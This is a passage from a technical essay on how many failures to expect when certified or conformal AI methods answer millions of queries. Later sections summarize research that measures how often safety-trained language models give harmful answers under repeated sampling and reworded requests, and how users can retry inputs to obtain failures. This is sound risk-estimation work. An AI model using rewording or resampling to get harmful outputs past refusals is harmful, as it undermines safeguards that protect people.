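PREDICT's answer differed from the smoothed classifier's on a share of ImageNet test images that was zero to two decimal places for every n. Cohen and colleagues approximated the smoothed classifier's exact answer with the most common class among 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

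### Corrections inside a certificate

Smoothing researchers use the union bound when one certificate depends on several estimates. Voráček describes a method by Horváth and colleagues that tries to certify an image with 100 noisy copies and, if that fails, tries 1,000, then 10,000, and finally 120,000. Each attempt is another chance to overestimate p. If each could do so with probability α, the certificate could be wrong with probability up to 4α. Horváth and colleagues therefore allow each attempt an error probability of only α/4, a Bonferroni correction.

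The division needn't be equal. One of Voráček's methods updates its bound whenever the number of copies reaches a power of two, and it allows the update at 2^k copies to fail with probability α/(k(k + 1)). These allowances are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than α, however long the method continues. To decide whether CIFAR-10 images were robust at a radius of 0.5, this method needed 635 copies on average, compared with 1,976 for Horváth and colleagues' method.

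Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, use a similar argument for models that predict several distinct outcomes, such as a car turning or waiting. They bound the probabilities for each group of outcomes and combine these bounds with a union bound.

These corrections apply to one input at a time. Voráček's α is the probability of wrongly declaring a single point robust. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022), which certifies models whose answers don't change when an object is moved or rotated, also gives a confidence of 1 − α for one prediction. A second input gets a new error allowance of α.

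α can be corrected for the number of inputs. Running CERTIFY with α = 10⁻⁷ on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would limit the chance of any false certificate to 0.001, though it would require a slightly smaller radius or more noise samples. Researchers seldom have a reason to make this correction because they report an average over the test set, but a company that promises its customers that no certificate is false would have a reason to make it.

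### Smoothing in applications of 2026

The usual setting hasn't changed much since 2019. In 2024 Voráček described α = 0.001 with n = 100,000 as standard practice. Newer applications use smoothing for other tasks, some with far more queries than a test set.

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to perceptual hashes, which are compact fingerprints of images that stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the image. Online platforms use these hashes to recognize new uploads of pictures they have already removed, but an attacker can alter a picture imperceptibly so that its hash no longer matches. The paper's proposed system, DualShield, adds noise to the stored picture and the upload many times, compares their hashes each time, and uses the majority result. It also slightly modifies pictures before they are first published to make later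 copies easier to match.

Sun and colleagues write in their abstract that no perturbation within a radius of about 0.3 can evade matching, but their formal statement holds with confidence at least 1 − α for each pair of pictures. The difference matters little for a single pair, but it matters for a platform that makes the comparison many times.

The average certified radius is 0.2993 for seven of the eight hashes tested, although the hashes work quite differently. This is almost certainly the largest radius that the number of noisy copies allows. Setting α = 0.001 and σ = 0.1 with 5,000 copies would give this value, as would other combinations.

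Sun and colleagues give no traffic figures, so any value of N is an assumption. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, one in a thousand is a copy of a stored picture, and the platform certifies each of these matches. It would then issue 100,000 certificates a day. With α = 0.001, up to 100 of these could be false on average, or about 36,500 a year.

The true number would probably be much lower because the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative. If nearly all pairs reach the largest possible radius, nearly all of their noisy copies agree. With 5,000 copies and α = 0.001, a pair whose true probability of matching is above 0.9986 can't receive a false certificate, and many pairs probably meet this condition.

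Attacks outside the certified radius would be a greater threat to the platform. Sun and colleagues attacked DualShield with full knowledge of the system, using perturbations of size 40, 90 and 180. On average across the eight hashes, 0.09% of attacks succeeded at size 40, 4.6% at size 90 and 30.8% at size 180, which visibly degraded the pictures. A thousand attempts at size 180 would produce about 300 evasions, even if every certificate were true.

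Figueiredo and colleagues tested their method on predicting the paths of other vehicles in a driving simulator and on steering a small drone around obstacles. In such uses, N can be large even for a single machine. A car that updated its prediction ten times a second would make 36,000 predictions an hour. If each prediction's bound could fail with probability 0.001, up to 36 bounds an hour could be false on average, or 36,000 across a fleet of a thousand cars. The α in their paper shouldn't be used in this multiplication, because it is the share of extreme outputs that the method discards at each end before averaging.

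## Conformal prediction: how many answers will be missed

Conformal prediction chooses its threshold so that its prediction sets miss the true answer at a rate close to α. An operator can therefore forecast the number of misses as well as limit it.

### From scores to a threshold

The common version of the method, split conformal prediction, gives each of the n_cal calibration examples a score, which is higher the worse the true answer fits the model's prediction. For house prices, the score can be the distance between the predicted and the actual price. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The method sorts these scores and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold, where

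k = ⌈(1 − α)(n_cal + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For each new query, it returns every answer that would score at or below the threshold.

With n_cal = 1,000 and α = 0.1, k is 900.9 rounded up to 901. If the 901st smallest error among the calibration houses is $40,000, a new house with a predicted price of $300,000 gets a range of $260,000 to $340,000.

The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new query. If the query is exchangeable with the calibration examples and no two scores tie, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true answer if that score takes one of the first 901 places, so the probability of coverage is exactly 901/1,001, or about 90.01%. If the calibration set is so small that k exceeds n_cal, no score can serve as the threshold, and the method must return every possible answer. At α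 = 0.1, nine examples are enough to avoid this.

### Why nearly Nα misses will happen

The same counting argument works for any α and n_cal, and gives the coverage theorem for conformal prediction:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n_cal + 1).

The left side needs only exchangeability. The right side also needs scores without ties. Restating both sides in terms of misses and adding them up over N queries gives

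N(α − 1/(n_cal + 1)) ≤ E[number of misses] ≤ Nα.

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration examples, the conformal guarantee implies an average of between 99,001 and 100,000 misses per million queries. The exact average is 99,900.

Installing a more accurate model and recalibrating it at the same α makes the sets smaller, but the average number of misses stays at 99,900. To get fewer misses, the operator has to lower α and accept larger sets.

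Rounding and ties can both lower the miss rate below α. Rounding matters when α is not much larger than 1/(n_cal + 1). With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.0015, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the miss rate is 1/1,001, a third less than α allows. Ties matter most in the extreme case where every answer has the same score, because every set then contains every answer and none are missed. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add the probability of a tie to the right side of the theorem, and they describe a randomized version of the method that avoids the problem. With continuous scores, such as errors in a predicted price, ties are rare enough to ignore.

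### One calibration set for every query

The figure of 99,900 is an average over possible calibration sets, but the operator uses the threshold from just one set for every query. If the 1,000 calibration houses happened to be easy to price, the threshold is too low and the answer to every later query is more likely to be missed.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives exactly how the shared threshold makes misses depend on one another. The hits and misses are equivalent to draws from an urn. For α = 0.1 and n_cal = 1,000, the urn starts with 901 white balls for hits and 100 black balls for misses. For each query, one ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. A miss on the first query therefore raises the probability of a miss on the second from 9.99% (100/1,001) to 10.08% (101/1,002). The probability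 rises because a miss is slight evidence that the threshold is too low.

The correlation between any two queries is only about 0.001, too small to notice among a hundred queries. But a million queries form about 500 billion pairs, and their small correlations add up to far more variation than independent queries would produce.

| Queries (N) | Average number of misses | Standard deviation if misses were independent | Standard deviation with one calibration set of 1,000 |
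|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 30 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 99,900 | 300 | 9,480 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99,900,000 | 9,480 | 9,470,000 |

As N grows, the share of queries the sets cover approaches a value that depends on the calibration set. Marques proved that this value follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters k and n_cal + 1 − k. In the example this is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 0.9001 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. This distribution is the same for any model and data, as long as the data are exchangeable and scores don't tie.

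Under the Beta distribution, a million queries will produce between about 82,000 and 119,000 misses with 95% probability. Nearly half of all possible calibration sets lead to more than 100,000 misses. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the average across calibration sets.

An unlucky calibration sample also keeps the miss rate high for as long as its threshold is in use. If the queries are independent draws from one population, the misses are independent given the threshold, and their number varies by only a few hundred from one million queries to the next. An operator who finds 112,000 misses in the first million should therefore expect about 112,000 in the second, rather than a return to the 10% rate.

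More labelled data reduce the uncertainty in the number of misses. Over ten million queries, a single calibration set of 1,000 examples gives that number a standard deviation of about 95,000. Drawing a fresh set of 1,000 for each million queries reduces this to about 30,000, and so does using all 10,000 examples from the start.

Marques also calculated how many calibration examples an operator needs to keep long-run coverage close to its target. For a 90% target and 95% confidence, keeping coverage within 5 percentage points takes 128 examples, within 1 point 3,448, and within half a point 13,821. Even a half-point difference means up to 5,000 more or fewer misses per million.

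*Asymptotics for conformal inference* (Gazin, 2024) gives a rule for large samples. Compared with an unlimited calibration set, a set of n_cal examples multiplies the variance of the miss rate over N queries by about (n_cal + N)/n_cal. For 1,000 examples and a million queries, the factor is 1,001, so the standard deviation in the table is about 32 times what it would be if misses were independent. Reducing the factor to 2 would require a million labelled examples.

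Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simpler formula for independent data. The chance that the long-run coverage falls short of 1 − α by Δ or more is at most e^(−2n_calΔ²). This bound is often loose. In the example, it limits the chance of a miss rate of 12% or more to 45%, while the Beta distribution puts that chance at about 2%. The Beta distribution is therefore the better choice for an operator, and any statistics package can compute it.

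None of this carries over automatically to full conformal prediction, an older version that takes more computation because it recomputes all the scores for each new query instead of setting data aside. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a scoring rule for which there is a probability close to α of drawing labelled data that make every future set miss. The average miss rate is still no more than α, so the marginal guarantee holds. With α = 0.1, an operator answering a million queries would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of a million misses. Nobody would choose such a rule in practice, but it shows that a marginal guarantee alone puts almost no limit on how misses are spread over a deployment.

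### The share of sets that miss

An operator with many queries usually cares about the false coverage proportion, the fraction of the N issued prediction sets that miss the true answer. Fermanian, Humbert and Blanchard (2025) state in *Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking* that its expected value is at most α. With many queries, the Beta law gives its distribution.

An operator who knows this distribution can control more than the average miss rate. Let δ be the deployment-wide failure probability, the largest acceptable probability that a stated bad event happens to the deployment as a whole. Here the bad event is a calibration set that leads to a long-run miss rate above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to limit its probability to δ by running the same method at a level slightly below α. For a miss rate of at most 0.1 with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration examples, the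 operator sets the threshold at the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st. The average falls to about 85,000 misses per million, and the chance that the long-run miss rate exceeds 10% falls from nearly one half to just under 5%.

This works only if the operator fixes α before looking at the results. In practice, people may try α = 0.01, find the sets too large to be useful, and move to 0.05. Several researchers have therefore looked for bounds that hold for all values of α at once.

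Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2024), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, rank each new true answer's score among the calibration scores. A set misses at level α exactly when its true answer's score ranks in the highest fraction α of the places. The calibration scores divide the number line into n_cal + 1 gaps, and each new true answer's score falls into one of them. Gazin and colleagues prove that the scores fall into the gaps in the same way that colours are drawn from an urn with n_cal + 1 colours. The two-colour urn, which Marques and, separately, Huang and colleagues used or implied in their results for a single α, is a special case.

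From the larger urn they derive a bound on the largest excess of the false coverage proportion over its expected value, across all α together. With τ = n_cal N/(n_cal + N), the probability that this excess is more than λ is at most

[1 + 2√(2π) λτ/√(n_cal + N)] × e^(−2τλ²).

τ stays below n_cal however large N becomes, so the size of the labeled calibration set limits how close the bound can come to α.

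For 1,000 calibration examples, a million queries and δ = 0.1, λ is about 0.035. With 90% probability, the number of misses is therefore at most about (α + 0.035) × 1,000,000 for all values of α at once, which gives 135,000 at α = 0.1 and 45,000 at α = 0.01. An operator who committed to a single α beforehand could use the exact distribution and get limits of about 112,000 and 14,000. Choosing α later therefore raises the limit by about a fifth at 0.1 but more than triples it at 0.01, because the margin stays at 0.035 while the real variation shrinks with α.

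*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) deals with this by simulation. The joint distribution of the ranks depends only on n_cal and N, so the method can simulate it from uniform random numbers, without real data. For each simulated deployment, it divides the excess of the false coverage proportion over α by √(α(1 − α)) and records the largest result across all α. It then takes the value that only a fraction δ of the simulations exceed and multiplies it by √(α(1 − α)) to get the margin at each α. The margin at α = 0.01 is therefore about a third of the margin at α = 0.1. In a test with 100 calibration examples and 100 queries, the straight-line bound of Gazin and colleagues was noticeably loose for α below 0.2, a range that includes nearly every value used in practice. The new bound stayed much closer to the simulated curves.

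Dividing by a number close to zero makes the excess erratic for very small α, so the version that Song and colleagues found best overall considers only values between 0.01 and 0.99. Below 0.01 its bound stops falling, so an operator who wants α = 0.0001 would get the same limit as for 0.01 and should lower the cut-off before running the simulation. Song and colleagues developed the method mainly for selecting candidates such as promising drugs, where this limitation matters less.

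*Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2025) constructs prediction sets so that, with a chosen probability, at least a chosen share of the sets in a batch contain the true answer. The sets can remain informative even when the calibration set is smaller than the batch, as is normal for a large service.

Fermanian and colleagues consider ranking, for instance placing new players among those whose relative strength a game's operator already knows. They give a closed formula for the margin above α. For 1,000 known items, a million new ones and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.09, so a nominal miss rate of 0.1 would become a guarantee of at most 0.19. They consider the formula too conservative for adjusting α, so they compute the adjustment numerically from the exact distribution. This seems the right choice for most operators, since the exact distribution is known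 and takes little compute to simulate. Promising that none of the million sets misses would take far more calibration data than any of these bounds requires.

### A group that always misses

A total of 100,000 misses per million can be spread evenly or fall disproportionately on a small group. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 calibration houses are converted barns, and that the model misjudges every barn more badly than any ordinary house. The barns then have the 50 highest scores. If the threshold is the 901st smallest score, the 99 scores above it belong to all 50 barns and 49 ordinary houses. The range is therefore right for about 95% of ordinary houses and wrong for every barn.

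More generally, if 5% of queries always miss, the other 95% can miss at a rate of 5.3% and the total is still 10%:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10.

In a million queries, the unlucky group then accounts for 50,000 queries and about 50,000 misses, while the other 50,000 misses are spread over the remaining 950,000 queries. An operator who checked only the overall miss rate would find the promised 10% and have no reason to look further.

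The usual remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's own calibration examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is then at least 1 − α within every group, if the operator defines the groups without looking at the calibration data. For the barns, the threshold becomes the 46th smallest of the 50 barn scores. Barn owners then get much wider ranges, owners of ordinary houses get narrower ones, and the ranges for each group miss about 10% of the time.

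Separate thresholds distribute the misses more fairly but hardly change the total. Of a million queries, about 4,900 barns and 94,900 ordinary houses now get a wrong range, 99,800 in all. Owners of ordinary houses will see almost twice as many wrong ranges as before. The guarantee for barns is also based on only 50 examples, so their long-run miss rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

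Groups can also depend on the true answer. If 1% of patients have a certain disease, a diagnostic tool could leave that disease out of every set and still reach 90% coverage. Because a new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, the method tests each possible diagnosis against the calibration patients who had it, and includes the diagnosis if the new patient's score would not be unusual among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this requires at least about 1/α examples of each diagnosis. A diagnosis with fewer will appear in every set. They also describe Mondrian conformal prediction, which generalizes these remedies to groups that depend on the input, the answer or both.

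Guaranteeing coverage for every individual input would be better still, but this is impossible for continuous inputs without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that achieved it for all possible data would have to return an infinitely long range with probability at least 1 − α. This is because prices might behave differently at one exact combination of floor area, age and location, and no calibration set would contain a house with exactly those values.

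A cruder guarantee covers groups that nobody has defined in advance. To keep the miss rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share γ of the queries, the operator can run the ordinary method at level αγ. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, that level is 0.005, which allows an average of at most 5,000 misses per million queries. Even if all 5,000 fell in a single group of 50,000 queries, the miss rate in that group would be 10%. The drawback is that all users get larger sets, including the many who belong to no badly served group.

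### Filtering the claims of a language model

A language model can phrase a correct answer in so many ways that a set of all plausible answers would be useless to a reader. Researchers mostly filter the model's answer instead. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced one such method, *conformal factuality*, in 2024, and *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) develops it further. The method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a risk score that estimates how likely it is to be wrong, and deletes every claim whose score exceeds a threshold. It fails if any false claim remains, so an answer with no claims left counts as a success.

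To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of answers whose claims someone has checked. In each answer, the false claim with the lowest risk score is the first to get through the filter as the threshold rises. With 1,000 checked answers and α = 0.1, the operator can raise the threshold as long as the filter lets a false claim through in no more than 99 of them. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the filter will then let a false claim through in at most 10% of new answers.

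Whether the failure rate is close to 10% depends on the model. If only 4% of its unfiltered answers contain a false claim, the filter deletes nothing at α = 0.1, and the failure rate is 4%. The right side of the coverage theorem no longer applies in this case, because all the answers without a false claim have the same score. If more than 10% of the unfiltered answers contain a false claim, the threshold falls among the scores that differ, and the failure rate will normally be close to 10%.

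Experiments support this. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that learns to combine the uncertainty scores of the parts of a chain of reasoning into a single score. Its measured coverage stayed close to 1 − α at every target level tested. It came closest among the methods that met the target, including variants that took the maximum, sum or average of the scores. Researchers consider this a strength, because coverage well above the target means that a method is more cautious than it needs to be. It also means that an operator can expect nearly Nα failures.

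OpenAI reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in 2025. Suppose that 1% of these asked for facts, that a filter of this kind checked each answer at α = 0.1, and that more than a tenth of the unfiltered answers contained a false claim. About 2.5 million answers a day would then still contain one after filtering. With 1,000 calibration answers, this number would vary depending on which answers were sampled, with a standard deviation of nearly 240,000 a day, and the deviation would last until the operator recalibrated. At α = 0.01, the daily number would fall to about 250,000, but the filter would have to delete more claims, including true ones.

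These figures also depend on how false claims are identified. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if its estimated support in a reference text reaches a fixed level, and suggests that a language-inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, could make the estimate. This makes it much easier to collect a large calibration set, but the guarantee then applies to the model's verdicts rather than to the truth of the claims. If the model wrongly approved a false claim in another 3% of answers, up to 13% of the filtered answers could contain one. At the example's 25 million answers a day, the additional 3% would be about 750,000 more failures a day, which the operator would count as successes.

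## When failures cluster or are sought out

The average number of failures is at most Nα whether failures occur one at a time or all at once. Almost everything else about them depends on how they are related. If a system answers a million queries and each fails with probability exactly 10⁻⁶, it averages one failure, but the distribution around that average can vary widely.

| Connection between failures | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures when there are any | Standard deviation |
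|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one query, picked at random, always fails | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 63.2% | 1.6 | 1 |
| Batches of 1,000 queries fail together | 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |
| All queries fail together or not at all | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The case where exactly one query always fails is artificial, but it shows that improving on the union bound requires some knowledge of how failures are related.

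The average number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same two numbers, supposing that a model answers a million queries a day, each with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful output. They conclude that the model would produce at least one such output a day on average. This is correct, but the formula they give, 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, is the chance of at least one harmful output in a day. That chance is 63% if failures are independent and could be far lower if they cluster.

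### Who would prefer which

Whether failures cluster doesn't matter to someone who sends a single query, because it fails with probability one in a million either way. It does matter if they ask twice to be safe. The chance that both answers fail is one in a trillion if failures are independent, but still one in a million if all queries fail together, in which case the second answer adds no protection.

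An operator who has promised customers that nothing will fail should prefer that queries either all fail or all succeed. The operator would then break the promise in one deployment in a million, compared with 63% of deployments if failures were independent.

Suppose the operator owes $10,000 for each failure, and the average bill is $10,000 whether or not failures cluster. If failures are independent, the bill reaches $100,000 in only about one deployment in nine million. If they all come together, the bill is usually zero but occasionally $10 billion. An operator with $1 billion could pay only a tenth of that, so $9,000 of the $10,000 average loss would fall on customers or insurers. Clustering therefore benefits an operator that can go bankrupt, at the expense of the people it would owe.

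Whether independent or clustered failures are worse also depends on the kind of harm. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, independent failures are worse, because at least one failure is about 632,000 times as likely as when failures cluster. Clustered failures are worse for harms that people can handle one at a time but not all at once. A hospital can treat one patient who received the wrong dose, but probably couldn't treat every patient if they all received wrong doses on the same morning.

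### What queries have in common

CERTIFY draws new noise for each image, which keeps failures independent when the images are fixed in advance. But drawing noise takes time, which gives people a reason to reuse it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a version of smoothing that avoids rounding errors but makes the noise slower to draw. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, certifying an ImageNet image took 129 seconds with fresh noise and under 9 seconds when the program drew the noise once and reused it for every image.

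The paper points out that when images share noise, each certificate stays valid but failures on different images are no longer independent. It adds that independence "is not required in the literature". A single certificate doesn't need it, but the test-set correction in Appendix D of Cohen and colleagues does, because it uses Bernstein's inequality for sums of independent variables. With fresh noise and α = 0.001, the chance of more than 24 false certificates among 10,000 images is at most 0.1%. With shared noise, the per-image guarantee still allows a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 are false.

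That extreme is very unlikely in practice. Noise that makes CERTIFY overestimate the winning class's probability for one image won't necessarily do so for a very different image. It probably would for nearly identical images, such as successive frames of a video.

Reused noise can also carry errors from one version of a model to the next. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) describes a way to certify an approximated version of a network, such as a compressed one, without starting again. The program stores the random seeds behind the original noise, recreates the same noisy copies, and estimates how often the two networks disagree on them. This is twice as fast as making the estimate with fresh noise. But if the original certificate rested on an overestimate, so does the new one, and an operator can't count on an update to remove false certificates.

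Storing results links failures more strongly. Since a certificate can take minutes to compute, a service could sensibly compute it once and serve it to everyone who sends the same input. If a million queries consist of 1,000 images, each sent by 1,000 people, there are only 1,000 independent chances of a failure, and each failure gives 1,000 people a false certificate.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes an earlier method that stores the result after certifying an input and gives every later input within the certified radius the same class. The method varies the noise level between inputs, which makes its radii mathematically invalid, and reusing stored results partly repairs this. Within a session, no later input can directly violate a stored certificate, because the program looks up the answer instead of computing it. But if the stored class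 is wrong, every later input within the radius also gets the wrong class.

In conformal prediction, all queries share a calibration set, and the Beta distribution describes how much the number of misses varies as a result. The effect is milder than with stored certificates, because an unlucky threshold raises the average risk somewhat but doesn't normally make every prediction set miss.

### Uneven risk

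With smoothing, α limits the failure probability of every query. A conformal guarantee or a measured failure rate gives only an average, and a few queries may carry much of the risk. Suppose that 1,000 of a million queries each fail with probability 1 in 1,000 and the rest never fail. The expected number of failures is one, and if failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%, just as if every query had a one-in-a-million chance of failing. An operator who looked only at totals would notice nothing unusual, but anyone who sends one of those 1,000 queries faces a thousand times the average risk.

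Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, study this unevenness in language models. These models' output is normally partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given behaviour.

Angell and colleagues measured how often such probabilities are small but not zero. They sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

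A language model judged which responses were harmful, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can affect the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even if none did. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that. If it makes them equally often for all the models, false alarms can explain apparent harmful answers to at most 17.9% of requests for any model.

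Small changes in wording matter even more. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, as different users might. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in the worst of the 25 rewordings, so a developer who tested only the original would have greatly underestimated the risk.

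### Forecasting the worst query

A developer can't measure the elicitation probability of every query that users will send, so Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from a small test. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, the worst-query risk is one in a million but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a probability of 0.5 and the others have zero, both risks are 50%.

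Their main method uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. It converts each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fits a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for the highest scores. If the line is extended, one query in n should exceed a score of −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast.

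Suppose the line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then reduces −log p by a sixth. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability is about 1 in 3,000 among 100,000 queries and about 1 in 800 among a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers computed the probability that each query would elicit one specific harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000.

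The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers a false sense of security.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. A developer could therefore use such a forecast to decide which risks to examine first, but shouldn't treat it as a limit like α.

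*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* helps explain why most of these forecasts were too high. The highest score in a test tends to belong to a rarer kind of query than the fitting procedure assumes. This makes the scores appear to rise faster than they do as queries get rarer, so the extended line tends to overshoot.

The forecast can instead be too low if deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The fitted line then describes only the other prompts. Even a short extrapolation can fail. In one of the paper's examples, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 toxic prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

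Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A forecast from ten values depends heavily on which queries are in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, far short of billions of queries. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though real attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, which would make them less sensitive to such changes.

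Most of their experiments measured the probability of one fixed answer, but a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead. They sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then reweight the results to match the original model. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original directly.

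They also report accurate forecasts of the worst-query risk on unseen queries, but their test was fairly easy. They randomly put 30% of 7,725 reworded requests in the test set and 70% in the simulated deployment. The deployment was little more than twice as large as the test set, and nearly every original request must have had rewordings in both.

### Users who retry

Some users look for failures on purpose. CERTIFY's guarantee still applies to the inputs they choose, because it holds for every fixed input, with the probability taken over the noise that the procedure draws. Choosing hard images instead of easy ones can raise the rate of false certificates to α, but not above it.

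If every query gets fresh noise, each one avoids a false certificate with probability at least 1 − α, even when the user picks each input after seeing all the earlier results. The probability that N queries all avoid one is therefore at least (1 − α)^N. With α = 10⁻⁶ and a million queries, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most about 63.2%, whatever strategy the user follows. The chance of a large number of false certificates is also no higher than it would be with independent failures at rate α.

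But a user may need only one failure and can send the same input again and again. At a true failure rate of 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 retries is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

At a failure rate of 10⁻³, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after 693 retries and 99% after about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues reported 110 seconds per ImageNet certificate, so 1,000 retries would take about 31 hours on one graphics card. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, 1,000 retries would produce a failure only 0.1% of the time.

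Retries need not come from an attacker. A vendor might run CERTIFY 20 times on an image with α = 0.001 and advertise the largest radius. The advertised certificate could then be false with probability up to 2%. The vendor could keep the limit at 0.1% by running each attempt with α = 0.00005, or by always publishing the first result.

A service can stop retries by storing its first result for each input, but if that result is a false certificate, everyone who sends that input will receive it. A slightly different input would still get a new draw unless the service also reserved a ball around each stored input.

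Reusing noise is much riskier when users choose their inputs. Earlier answers can reveal something about the noise, and once later inputs depend on that noise, the guarantee no longer covers them. The union bound doesn't help, because it would have to cover every image a user might choose, and there are 256^3,072 possible CIFAR-10 images. Reusing noise is therefore reasonable for a test set fixed in advance, but a public service should draw new noise for each query.

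### Chosen queries in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers no such protection, because its guarantee is an average over queries that are exchangeable with the calibration examples, and queries that someone picks for their difficulty are not. In the converted-barn example, the price range was wrong for every barn and for about 5% of ordinary houses. A user who asks only about barns gets a wrong range every time, even though α is 0.1 and the theorem still holds.

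This can happen without any bad intent. Estate agents may trust their own judgment on ordinary houses and consult the system mainly about unusual ones. If barns rise from 5% of queries to 20% while the threshold stays the same, the miss rate becomes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.052 ≈ 24%.

The operator then gets about 240,000 misses per million queries instead of 100,000. A separate threshold for barns would bring their average miss rate back to about 10%, but a user could still pick the barns that are hardest to price.

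The standard method returns the same set every time for a given query, so resending the query usually doesn't help. Once someone finds a query whose set omits the true answer, everyone who sends that query gets the same faulty set. Recalibration corrects the set only if the new threshold is at least as high as the true answer's score.

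## What a smaller α costs

An operator who finds Nα too large can choose a smaller α, but the extra resources needed differ greatly between the two methods. In randomized smoothing, the number of noisy copies grows with log(1/α), so cutting α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ takes about three times as much computing. In conformal prediction, the number of labelled examples grows with 1/α, so the same cut takes a million times as many examples.

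Reducing α increases the required sample size much faster in conformal prediction than in CERTIFY, because α measures something different in each. CERTIFY estimates how often the winning class comes up under noise, and α is the risk that its lower bound on that frequency is too high. A somewhat larger sample makes a given overestimate far less likely. In conformal prediction, α is the frequency of misses, so finding a threshold that only one true answer in a million exceeds requires about a million true answers.

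### The largest radius that n copies support

The best result CERTIFY can get is that all n noisy copies fall in the picked class. If the class has true probability p, this happens with probability pⁿ. The lower bound p_low is the value of p that makes this probability equal to α, so p_low = α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For large n, α^(1/n) is almost exactly 1 − ln(1/α)/n, so the limit depends only on the ratio of ln(1/α) to n. With n = 100,000, the limit is about 3.81σ at α = 10⁻³, 3.64σ at 10⁻⁶ and 3.53σ at 10⁻⁹. Keeping it at 3.81σ takes 300,000 copies at α = 10⁻⁹, and another 100,000 for each further thousandfold cut in α.

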